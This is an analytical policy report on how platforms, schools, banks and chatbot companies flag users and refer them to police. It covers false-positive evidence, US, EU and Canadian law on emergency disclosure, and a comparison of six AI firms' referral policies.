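Friends' comments helped show how urgent a post was. When someone was in immediate danger, friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "I'm here for you". Facebook described reports and comments from friends and family as its strongest signal. A chatbot company has no such signal, because nobody who knows the warehouse worker sees what he types.

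Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks in a month. By September 2018, Facebook (2018) had counted over 1,000 that began with its software. Two months later the reported total was 3,500, such a large increase that the two figures may not measure the same thing. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) noted that the company would not say how many of the 3,500 had been real emergencies.

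Facebook was sending police to people's homes in large numbers, but in most cases it may not have known whether it had been right to do so. The law professor Mason Marks asked the company about this for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the main critique of the system. A spokeswoman replied that most of the time Facebook did not learn the outcome, because first responders usually kept it confidential.

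Marks also criticised the training data. Facebook had no medical records or records of actual suicides, so its software learned to recognise what users and reviewers thought looked suicidal. Such software can match the reviewers' judgments more and more often without getting better at predicting suicide. A chatbot company that trained its detector on its reviewers' past decisions would have the same problem, and might mistake agreement with its reviewers for accuracy.

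His other main concern was the visit itself. In January 2018, police answered a 911 call about a high-school student, John Albers, who had reportedly threatened suicide during a video chat. An officer shot him dead as he drove the family's minivan out of the garage. Facebook's software played no part in that case, but the wellness checks it prompted sent police into similar situations. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the researchers Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who counted 1,362 people with mental health issues killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all the people police killed. The count covers every kind of encounter, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a wellness check is, but it does show that a wrong report can occasionally lead to a death.

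Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, in one way resembles a chatbot more closely, because people write to it privately about their troubles. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018), the service reported sending police and other first responders to users' homes over 11,500 times. But its users have chosen to contact a crisis service, and a counsellor can ask them questions before calling anyone, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI reads a conversation the user was having with a machine.

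### School monitoring and police searches of public posts

Thousands of American school districts pay for software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices, including essays, emails and chats. Well-known products such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian look for signs that a student might hurt themselves or others, and alert school staff and sometimes the police.

The companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that kept their own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found from records in Lawrence, Kansas, that Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college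 essay that contained the words "mental health".

Lawrence officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 60, and all of them fell within those ten months, about one alert in 20 concerned an emergency. Many parents would accept that rate, but it can't be applied to attacks alone, because the officials did not separate suicide from violence, and suicidal teenagers are far more common than teenagers planning a shooting. The same officials also decided what counted as an imminent threat, and nobody can know how many of those cases would have ended in a death.

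The Seattle Times and the Associated Press investigated school monitoring in Vancouver, Washington. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, the version of the story carried by Value the Markets, reports that nearly 2,200 students triggered a Gaggle alert in a year, about 10% of enrolment. That is 100 times the rate in the earlier worked example, which assumed that software would flag 0.1% of harmless users a year. At the district's arts school, about one in four students triggered an alert. A student there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene, which suggests that the worry about novelists is realistic.

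Staff in Vancouver defend even the false alarms. One counsellor said an alert gave her a chance to meet a student she might not have met before. But an alert can reveal something the student had chosen not to tell the school. The reporters obtained unredacted student files through a records request and found that Gaggle had potentially outed at least six students to school officials, after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. Software that scans for distress will tend to flag such writing, because these students often write about their sexuality and their unhappiness together.

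GoGuardian's flags also lack context. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2023 that the software had flagged college application sites, counselling pages and the text of Genesis.

In August 2023, a false alarm in Tennessee led to a 13-year-old girl spending a night in jail. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the chat, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

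Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which is meant to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. A teacher who knew the girl and her friends could probably have recognised the joke within minutes, but a rule of immediate reporting leaves little time for a conversation first.

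Even recorded outcomes can be hard to judge. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows authorities to order a psychiatric evaluation. Hospitalisation may have saved some of these children's lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. The district has not published what the doctors found, so it is unclear how many of the 72 hospitalisations were justified.

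Lurye also describes a case that closely resembles a chatbot referral. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, which only selected friends can see. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. No teacher or counsellor considered the message before it reached law enforcement.

Police and colleges have also searched public posts themselves. The ACLU of Massachusetts reported in 2018 that Boston police had used a program called Geofeedia between 2014 and 2016 to search social media for terms that included "#MuslimLivesMatter" and "ummah", an Arabic word for the Muslim community. Social Sentinel, a service that scanned students' public posts, was sold to colleges as a way to prevent suicides and shootings, but The Dallas Morning News found in 2022 that some colleges had used it to watch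 protests. The users of both tools chose what to look for, and who makes that choice matters for chat scanning too, because software that can find a murder plan can find plans for a demonstration just as easily.

School monitoring is more like chat scanning than Facebook's system was, because the software reads drafts, fiction and half-formed thoughts that the writer never meant to publish. Students at a Florida arts school that used Lightspeed Alert said two of them had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and deleted it, and that staff or police took them away about five minutes later. The big difference is that a school, unlike a chatbot company, knows its students. It can send for the author the same morning, look at the assignment and phone a parent. Lawrence could dismiss two-thirds of its alerts this way. A chatbot company would usually have to involve the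 police, or a contact the user had named, to learn as much.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American technology companies send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs a clearinghouse called the CyberTipline. NCMEC works out where the offence took place, if it can, and passes the report to police in that area. The law requires companies to report only the material they already know about. Many also search for it, though the law doesn't require them to.

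NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports that year. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC marked 53,000 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, or about one in 400.

Much of this depends on hash-matching against a list of known images. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. So people make the difficult judgement before the software runs, and can check it by looking at the image again. Knowingly possessing such an image is also a crime, whatever the owner plans to do next.

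None of this is true of a threat typed to a chatbot. Even if a thousand people had typed the same words, a match would not show which of them meant it. A reviewer has to predict what the writer will do, and rereading the text cannot confirm the prediction.

Police can also struggle to decide which child-abuse reports to investigate first. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and technology companies. Officers said that two reports could look almost identical, each describing a person who had uploaded one illegal image, but one investigation would lead nowhere and the other would uncover a man who was abusing a child. Even if the software had identified both images correctly, the officers could not tell from the reports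 which man to visit first.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) considered only 49% of the child-abuse reports it received in 2022 to be actionable. The others lacked information or concerned images that had gone viral, which people often share out of outrage or as a sick joke. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%, and one officer thought that 3.8% of the reports in his state had led to a child's rescue or to help for a child facing sexual blackmail. Most of the people Grossman and colleagues interviewed still valued the system highly. One federal employee compared it to 911, where nobody expects every call to end in a prosecution.

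Delays also lead to lost evidence. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, companies at the time had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time police followed up. Police might also need a warrant to open a file if no employee had viewed it before reporting it, so a company that automates its reports to save staff time can create more work for police.

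In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI", none of which concerned AI-generated material. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, January 2026) explains that Amazon had scanned the data it used to train its AI models and reported apparent matches with known abuse images. News coverage wrongly took the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives. The reports did not include the files or their fingerprints, so NCMEC could not check them.

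By the end of the year Amazon had sent 1.1 million such reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* sorts the AI-related reports of 2025 as follows:

| Kind of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| User worked on or altered an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to know what | over 133,000 |
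| User uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate abuse images | over 30,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Other AI companies also sent poor reports. NCMEC lists Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. The list also includes Lightspeed Systems, which makes the school monitoring software. NCMEC says xAI and Amazon improved significantly in early 2026, so public criticism may have helped.

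OpenAI sent about 75,000 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2025. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material* cites an estimate that this was 80 times as many as a year earlier. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597, or around 63,000 a quarter, which is roughly 300 for each of its recent referrals over violence. Part of the reason must be that the law requires companies to report child-abuse material but leaves referrals over violence to their judgement.

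The REPORT Act of 2024 offers some evidence of how a duty to report affects the number of reports. It extended the duty to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the act. Enticement is closer to a chatbot case than a known image is, because a company often has to recognise it from a conversation. But unlike a chatbot conversation, that conversation is with a child, and the messages are themselves evidence of the crime. NCMEC believes the increase reflects crimes that companies had not been reporting. That may be right, but NCMEC has not published the share of the new reports that led police to an offender, so the increase could also include many weak reports.

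Companies have also reported innocent parents. In 2022 The New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The Times found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same story. The photographs were new, so they could not have matched a list of known abuse images. Google used a classifier that recognises the kind of thing a picture shows, and it flagged them without any information about the nurse's request. A chatbot company looking for violent plans has to rely almost entirely on classifiers.

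### Banks' suspicious activity reports

American banks have to monitor their customers' transactions and report the ones that look criminal. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a bank must file a suspicious activity report if a transaction of at least $5,000 gives it "reason to suspect" a link to crime. It must also file one if a transaction of that size has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. Casinos, brokers and money-transfer firms have similar duties. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer.

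The number of reports has risen for a quarter of a century. In an earlier review, GAO found that filings by banks and similar institutions had grown from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million from all types of institution, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The reports stay in a database that 464 agencies can search, whereas a chatbot referral goes to a particular police force because of a particular danger. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, has proposed a reporting duty for chatbot companies similar to the one for banks, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*.

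According to FinCEN, a bank or other business had filed at least one report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened in 2025. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to such reports. Like the studies of past attackers, these figures start from known suspects. They don't measure how many of the reports prove useful, which determines the value of the system. The 88.6% also includes routine notices that banks must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash.

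Even when a case has a related report, the report may not have started it. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with a suspicious activity report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that this was about 275 investigations. The title's comparison is unfair because most of the 28.7 million filings are the routine cash notices, while the 275 are only the cases that began with a suspicious activity report. Still, only about one in 17,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports started an IRS investigation. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share that starts an investigation somewhere must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. GAO found that the government has no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its money-laundering investigations.

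*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large American banks, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million software alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so their staff dismissed about 96% of the alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 drew an inquiry. The institute lobbies for banks that find the reporting duty expensive, and police can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of useful reports is probably higher than 4%.

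The best independent figures come from Italy. *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025) used official data from 2009 to 2021 and found that one report in 16 added relevant information to an existing criminal case, while one in 99 led to a new investigation. Although the state justified the system as a way to fight money laundering, about 88% of the new cases concerned other offences, such as fraud, loan-sharking and tax evasion. This may be welcome in banking, where the offences are related. But a person who confides in a chatbot may mention drugs, immigration problems or unpaid taxes, and police who receive the conversation because of a threat will see those too.

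*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) offers an economic model of why banks keep filing so many reports that nobody uses. Banks face fines if they fail to report money laundering. When the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by reporting almost anything. The authorities can then no longer pick out the serious cases, so more reports can provide less information.

Suppose that filing a report costs a bank $200 and that missing a money launderer would cost it $2 million in fines. Under the decision rule from the worked example, the bank serves its own interests best by reporting every customer who has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a launderer. The calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers because the bank does not bear it. These sums are invented, but real penalties can be much larger, and FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. A chatbot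 company that faced heavy penalties for missing an attacker, and none for reporting a harmless user, would have the same reason to report nearly everyone its software flagged.

The evidence for the model is reasonably good but mixed. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared EU countries between 2006 and 2014, when the number of reports per person rose by almost 240% on average. Countries with more reports did have more convictions, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for the general upward trend in both numbers. They also mention that compliance officers at several banks speak of "defensive reports", filed to protect the bank. However, convictions for money laundering are a narrow measure of success. If the Italian pattern holds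 elsewhere, they would not include most of the cases that reports set off.

Pressure from regulators doesn't always lead to useless reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Jensen and colleagues also cite research on the Netherlands, where reports fell and convictions rose while the opposite happened in the United States. The researchers attribute the Dutch results to a more cooperative relationship between banks and the authorities. An inspector can review how a bank decides what to report, including the reports it chose not to file, while a fine for a missed case punishes only failure to report.

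### What carries over to private conversations

The findings about institutions probably apply to chatbot companies with little change, because these companies would face the same pressures whatever their users typed. Amazon over-reported out of caution, and American banks appear to do so out of fear. In both cases, someone else had to sort through the reports. Facebook usually did not learn whether its warnings were right.

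The accuracy figures are much harder to apply to chatbot conversations. A suicidal post on Facebook is addressed to other people, and their replies help show how serious it is. A known abuse image is illegal wherever it is found. A chatbot conversation may have no audience, victim or illegal content, and it may be the only place where the user has said what they are thinking.

Chat logs have one advantage over the records used in these older schemes. Marple argues that an investigator can learn far more from a conversation than from a search for "how to bomb", because the user explains himself and answers questions. That should help reviewers understand what someone is thinking about, though Marple concedes that novelists, people acting out fantasies and researchers testing the chatbot can all sound convincing. School monitoring software reads the material most similar to chat logs, and many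 of its false alarms have come from this kind of writing. Schools could resolve those alarms by talking to the student.

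## Laws and company policies: when a provider may report a user

US federal law does not require a chatbot company to report a user who seems about to kill someone, though it does require banks to report suspicious customers. A chatbot company may report a user in an emergency, and it largely decides for itself what counts as one.

### The emergency exception in American law

The main statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other messages that service providers hold for their customers. It forbids providers to disclose the contents of those messages, with some exceptions. Under the exception that best fits referrals, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), a provider may disclose contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure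 without delay. This exception appears in the 2010 U.S. Code, and a later version on the legal website FindLaw has the same wording.

Good faith is a lenient test because it depends on what the company honestly believed, even if that belief was wrong. The original 2001 exception required the company to "reasonably" believe there was an "immediate" danger, but Congress removed both words a year later. If OpenAI did refer the man in Strasbourg, the referral would not be unlawful just because police found no weapon.

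The danger can be to anyone, including the user, so OpenAI's practice of not reporting suicidal adults to the police is its own choice rather than a legal requirement. The exception also doesn't require a named target or a date. "Without delay" describes how quickly the company needs to disclose, and a man who has bought a rifle and written that he will use it may need to be stopped today even if he hasn't chosen a day. The test that OpenAI applied to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, "credible and imminent planning", therefore seems to have been stricter than the law's. Still, a vague violent scenario would be hard to call an emergency if nothing suggested that the user was preparing to act on it.

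The company may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. A parallel exception in the U.S. Code covers account records, such as the user's name and address.

The Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local one, so a company can't use this exception to send a conversation directly to police in France, Brazil or Canada. That would explain why the warnings about users in Strasbourg and Espírito Santo went through the FBI, and it limits what OpenAI can do with the direct police contacts it promised Canada. A company may give account records to anyone except an American governmental entity, so OpenAI could probably give Canadian police a user's identity more easily than the user's messages.

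The Act also requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, received information about through emergency disclosures. The report must summarise the basis for disclosures in investigations that closed without criminal charges. If the report separated chatbots from email, it would be the closest thing in existing law to a count of false positives, although it leaves out disclosures to local police.

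Two other exceptions might apply. One permits disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. The other covers evidence of a crime that the provider obtained "inadvertently", so it probably does not cover a conversation found by software that searches for such evidence.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that this emergency framework was built for email and messaging. Companies now apply it to chatbot conversations, which are unusually intimate and hard to interpret.

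### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act applies to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, these two categories probably made more sense in 1986.

A chatbot seems to fit both, since it transmits what a user types and keeps a history of it. But *Colorado Lawyer*'s *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision on whether a private conversation with a chatbot is a protected "electronic communication". Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that a prompt qualifies even though nobody is on the other end, because Congress's definition doesn't require a second person. They compare it to a file uploaded for storage, which also qualifies. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying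 Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have readily treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for over 20 years.

Federal investigators seem to agree, because they cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a summary of a 2026 conference panel by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that practitioners also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots. They acknowledged that a court could rule otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

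Another doubt comes from a case about Snap and Meta, in which a California appeals court held in 2024 that the Act's ban on disclosure does not protect content that a company may also use for its own business purposes. The companies challenged this reading in the state's supreme court, arguing that the Act is unambiguous, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025). The appeals court's reasoning could also mean that the ban does not protect conversations that AI companies use to train their models.

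If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, its ban on disclosing conversations wouldn't apply, so companies wouldn't need the emergency exception to report users. They could send the police a conversation that nobody considered an emergency. Users would have to rely on state privacy laws, consumer-protection law and the company's own promises for protection.

The Act also permits disclosure with consent, which might allow companies to make such a report. A company could argue that users consented when they accepted terms with a broad reporting clause. It could also argue that it was the intended recipient of the prompt and so could itself consent to the disclosure. A court might well reject both arguments, but they give companies a reason to keep broad reporting clauses in their terms.

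### Private searches and government mandates

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it restricts only the government. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the government could use papers that private individuals had stolen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already seen. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can scan conversations without suspecting the users of anything, and the police can read what its reviewers have read.

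Police may need a warrant to examine material that the company's employees have not viewed. Appeals courts disagree about whether they need one to open reported abuse images that no employee has opened. Chat referrals usually avoid this problem because a reviewer has read the flagged conversation. But if a company sent two months of messages and its reviewer had read only a dozen, a defendant could argue that police needed a warrant to read the rest.

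That argument depends on the user having a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the doctrine by protecting phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that no federal court seemed to have decided whether chatbot histories get the same protection.

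If the government required a company to search users' chats, the search could legally count as the government's own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after some accidents and permitted tests in other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results.

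Laws on child sexual abuse material require companies to report what they find but don't require them to look for it. Appeals courts relied on that distinction in *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013) when they held that AOL had acted as a private company, rather than for the government, in searching its users' email. A law that required companies only to report the violent plans they came across would probably survive on the same reasoning. If the law ordered them to scan every conversation, the scanning would almost certainly be a government search. A law that punished companies for each attacker they missed and protected those that scanned would be harder to classify, because under *Skinner* strong government encouragement can be enough to turn a private search into a government one.

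Courts allow some government searches without a warrant. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court upheld the drug tests because their purpose was railway safety. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it struck down a public hospital's practice of testing pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and giving the results to police. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but it used the threat of prosecution to do so. Compulsory chat scanning would be more like the hospital's testing than the railway's if the results went straight to the police. Judges might then exclude the conversations from trials, which could make it harder to convict attackers.

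### The European Union's duty to report

European law goes further than American law by requiring a hosting service, under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place". The threat need not be imminent, so Article 18 could require a company to report someone who would not meet OpenAI's published threshold.

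Whether Article 18 applies to chatbots is unclear. The act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request, and the information does not have to be public. Keeping users' prompts, files and conversation histories, as ChatGPT does, fits this definition. But the company generates the replies itself, and a court could see storage as incidental to a service that mainly produces text. Classifying ChatGPT's search function as an online search engine, a separate category in the act, would not settle whether Article 18 applies.

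If Article 18 does apply, the company must tell the authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't work out which member state that is, it must tell Europol or the authorities of its own member state. For a user in Strasbourg, a report to the FBI would not be enough.

The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and its preamble states that Article 18 provides no legal basis for profiling people to identify possible crimes. Because companies only have to report what they already know, a company that scans less will have fewer reports to make.

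Scanning and reporting must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies, the duty to report is a legal basis for sending a conversation to the police. Otherwise, the company would probably cite its legitimate interests or the need to protect someone's life.

The EU's Court of Justice limited both options in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites. It held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with police to prevent or detect crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. It also cannot cite the protection of life to justify collecting data in a purely abstract and preventive way.

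Under the second ruling, a company could still report a particular person who seems dangerous or in danger, but it would find it harder to justify scanning everyone's conversations for murder plans. The company could answer that it scans to enforce its own rules and keep its service safe, which are more plausibly business interests. But conversations often reveal the user's health, sexuality or religion, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for using such data.

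European companies could therefore be penalized for reporting too much as well as for reporting too little, which is what American banks mainly fear. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

### Canada's privacy law

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the law allowed a referral but did not require one. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, normally requires consent before a company discloses personal information. One exception lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. Another permits disclosure to a person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life,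 health or security.

OpenAI could probably have used one of these exceptions in June 2025 if its reviewers thought the danger was serious enough. Its own threshold, rather than Canadian law, therefore seems to be why it didn't report the user.

A company that relies on the emergency exception must notify the user in writing without delay if he is alive, but the exception for crimes has no such requirement. Canadian law thus already contains a version of the notice that American companies do not promise, though a company can avoid giving it by relying on the exception for crimes instead.

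### Can words typed only to a chatbot be a criminal threat?

A referral can be lawful even if the user has committed no crime, because the emergency exception depends on danger. But if the conversation itself is a crime, police can arrest the user for it without finding a weapon or a victim.

Florida's written-threats statute applies to anyone who sends, posts or transmits a threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A violation is a second-degree felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins. The sheriff said the woman told investigators she used Claude as a diary, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

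If she had written the same words in a paper diary, she would not have transmitted them to anyone. Prosecutors can argue that she sent them to a company whose employees could and did read them. The defence can answer that the statute concerns readers the writer has some reason to expect. The statute's history slightly favours the defence. It once covered only threats sent to the target or the target's family, and legislators widened it in 2018 after a court ruled that it did not cover a student's threatening tweets. They were concerned with public posts, but their wording is broad enough to include much more.

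The constitutional limit on prosecuting threats comes from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer, and Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he understood how threatening they were. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence.

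Someone who believes that nobody will read a conversation may not be aware of any such risk. Counterman wrote to a real person, so the Court did not have to consider this situation. Clear warnings that company staff may read chats and call the police would be fairer to chatbot users, but they would also weaken this defence and could make users easier to convict.

Some users plainly want someone to read their words. In July 2026, a person told Claude to call 911 and report that he was taking explosives to Anthropic's office. Even so, prosecutors would have to prove more in California than in Florida. California requires proof that the speaker intended the words as a threat and that the words put the victim in sustained fear. In this case, an Anthropic analyst told police he did not believe the company was afraid.

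Darren Zhou's conviction in Florida does not settle the question, because he pleaded guilty. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval for any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Under their proposal, prosecutors could still follow the ordinary rules to use the conversation as evidence of another crime, such as stalking.

### What six companies publish

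Because the emergency exception gives companies much discretion, their policies are often the only guide to who will be reported. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six American companies with eight criteria for a justified referral. They based the criteria partly on the emergency exception and the rules on when doctors and therapists may break confidentiality.

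| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A risk of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparently at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgment | A decision based on facts in the conversation, with human review and published deciding factors | Required |
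| Recipient | Police receive only cases of risk to others | Recommended |
| Minimisation | The company states what it transfers and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation for punishment | Recommended |
| Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user after a referral | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

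A presumptive condition must hold unless a narrow exception the company has published applies. The proposed exception would cover a user who has bought a gun for an attack but not chosen a place or date, if a reviewer confirmed that he intended to attack and realistically could. The warehouse worker from the first section has set no date, so his case would depend on whether a reviewer thought he had begun to prepare.

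Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight points. They left out later use, which is up to the state, and split notice into two points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and the majority decided the other seven.

| Company | When it may disclose a conversation | Names the police or government as a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its privacy policy adds safety, rights, property and violations of law or its terms | Yes |
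| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and "investigating suspicious activity" | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers. Its privacy statement adds public safety and its own rights and property | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property. Its consumer terms also allow reports "at our sole discretion" | Yes |
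| xAI | To protect rights, property or anyone's personal safety | No |
| Google | To protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No |

OpenAI gave the most detail, and was the only company to say that people decide on referrals or to describe the steps from detection to the police. No company listed the facts that would lead to a referral, and none required an identifiable target. None promised to tell users after reporting them, although five of the six generally promise to notify users when a government demands their data.

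Cheon and colleagues argue that companies could be more precise, because OpenAI and Meta already specify which conversations trigger alerts to relatives or trusted contacts and who reviews them. A company may fear that publishing its criteria would help attackers avoid detection. To limit that risk, the company would disclose only the deciding facts under the proposal, such as a weapon or a date, and not its detection software. This would still help a careful attacker somewhat, since he could learn what to leave out.

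### When a safety notice and a privacy policy disagree

OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 describes an imminent and credible risk to others, while its privacy policy of September 2026 lets the company share data with governments to protect property, among other reasons. OpenAI has not stated which document governs referrals, and it looks much more restrained if the notice overrides the policy.

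The researchers first assumed that the broad provisions applied, then decided that the more specific document should prevail and redid the seven affected judgments. OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks to other people's safety under the second reading, but no company does under the first. All three researchers agreed on severity, imminence and target for OpenAI in both rounds, even though their answers changed between rounds. Their high rate of agreement therefore shows that they applied the rules consistently, but not which reading is right.

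The generous reading may be wrong. The privacy policy is newer than OpenAI's notice, and in the notice OpenAI promises to contact the police "when" a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk, not "only when", so it does not rule out reports in less urgent cases. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies add "only" or state explicitly that the narrow notice takes priority.

Other results depend on similar choices about which statements to count. Only Microsoft mentions limiting how much information it sends, but it does so on a company-wide page that might not apply to its chatbot, Copilot. Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death" in its policy on government requests, but the researchers did not count this because it seems to concern emergencies in which officials have already asked for data. If it also covers reports the company initiates, Anthropic's policy looks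 somewhat more specific.

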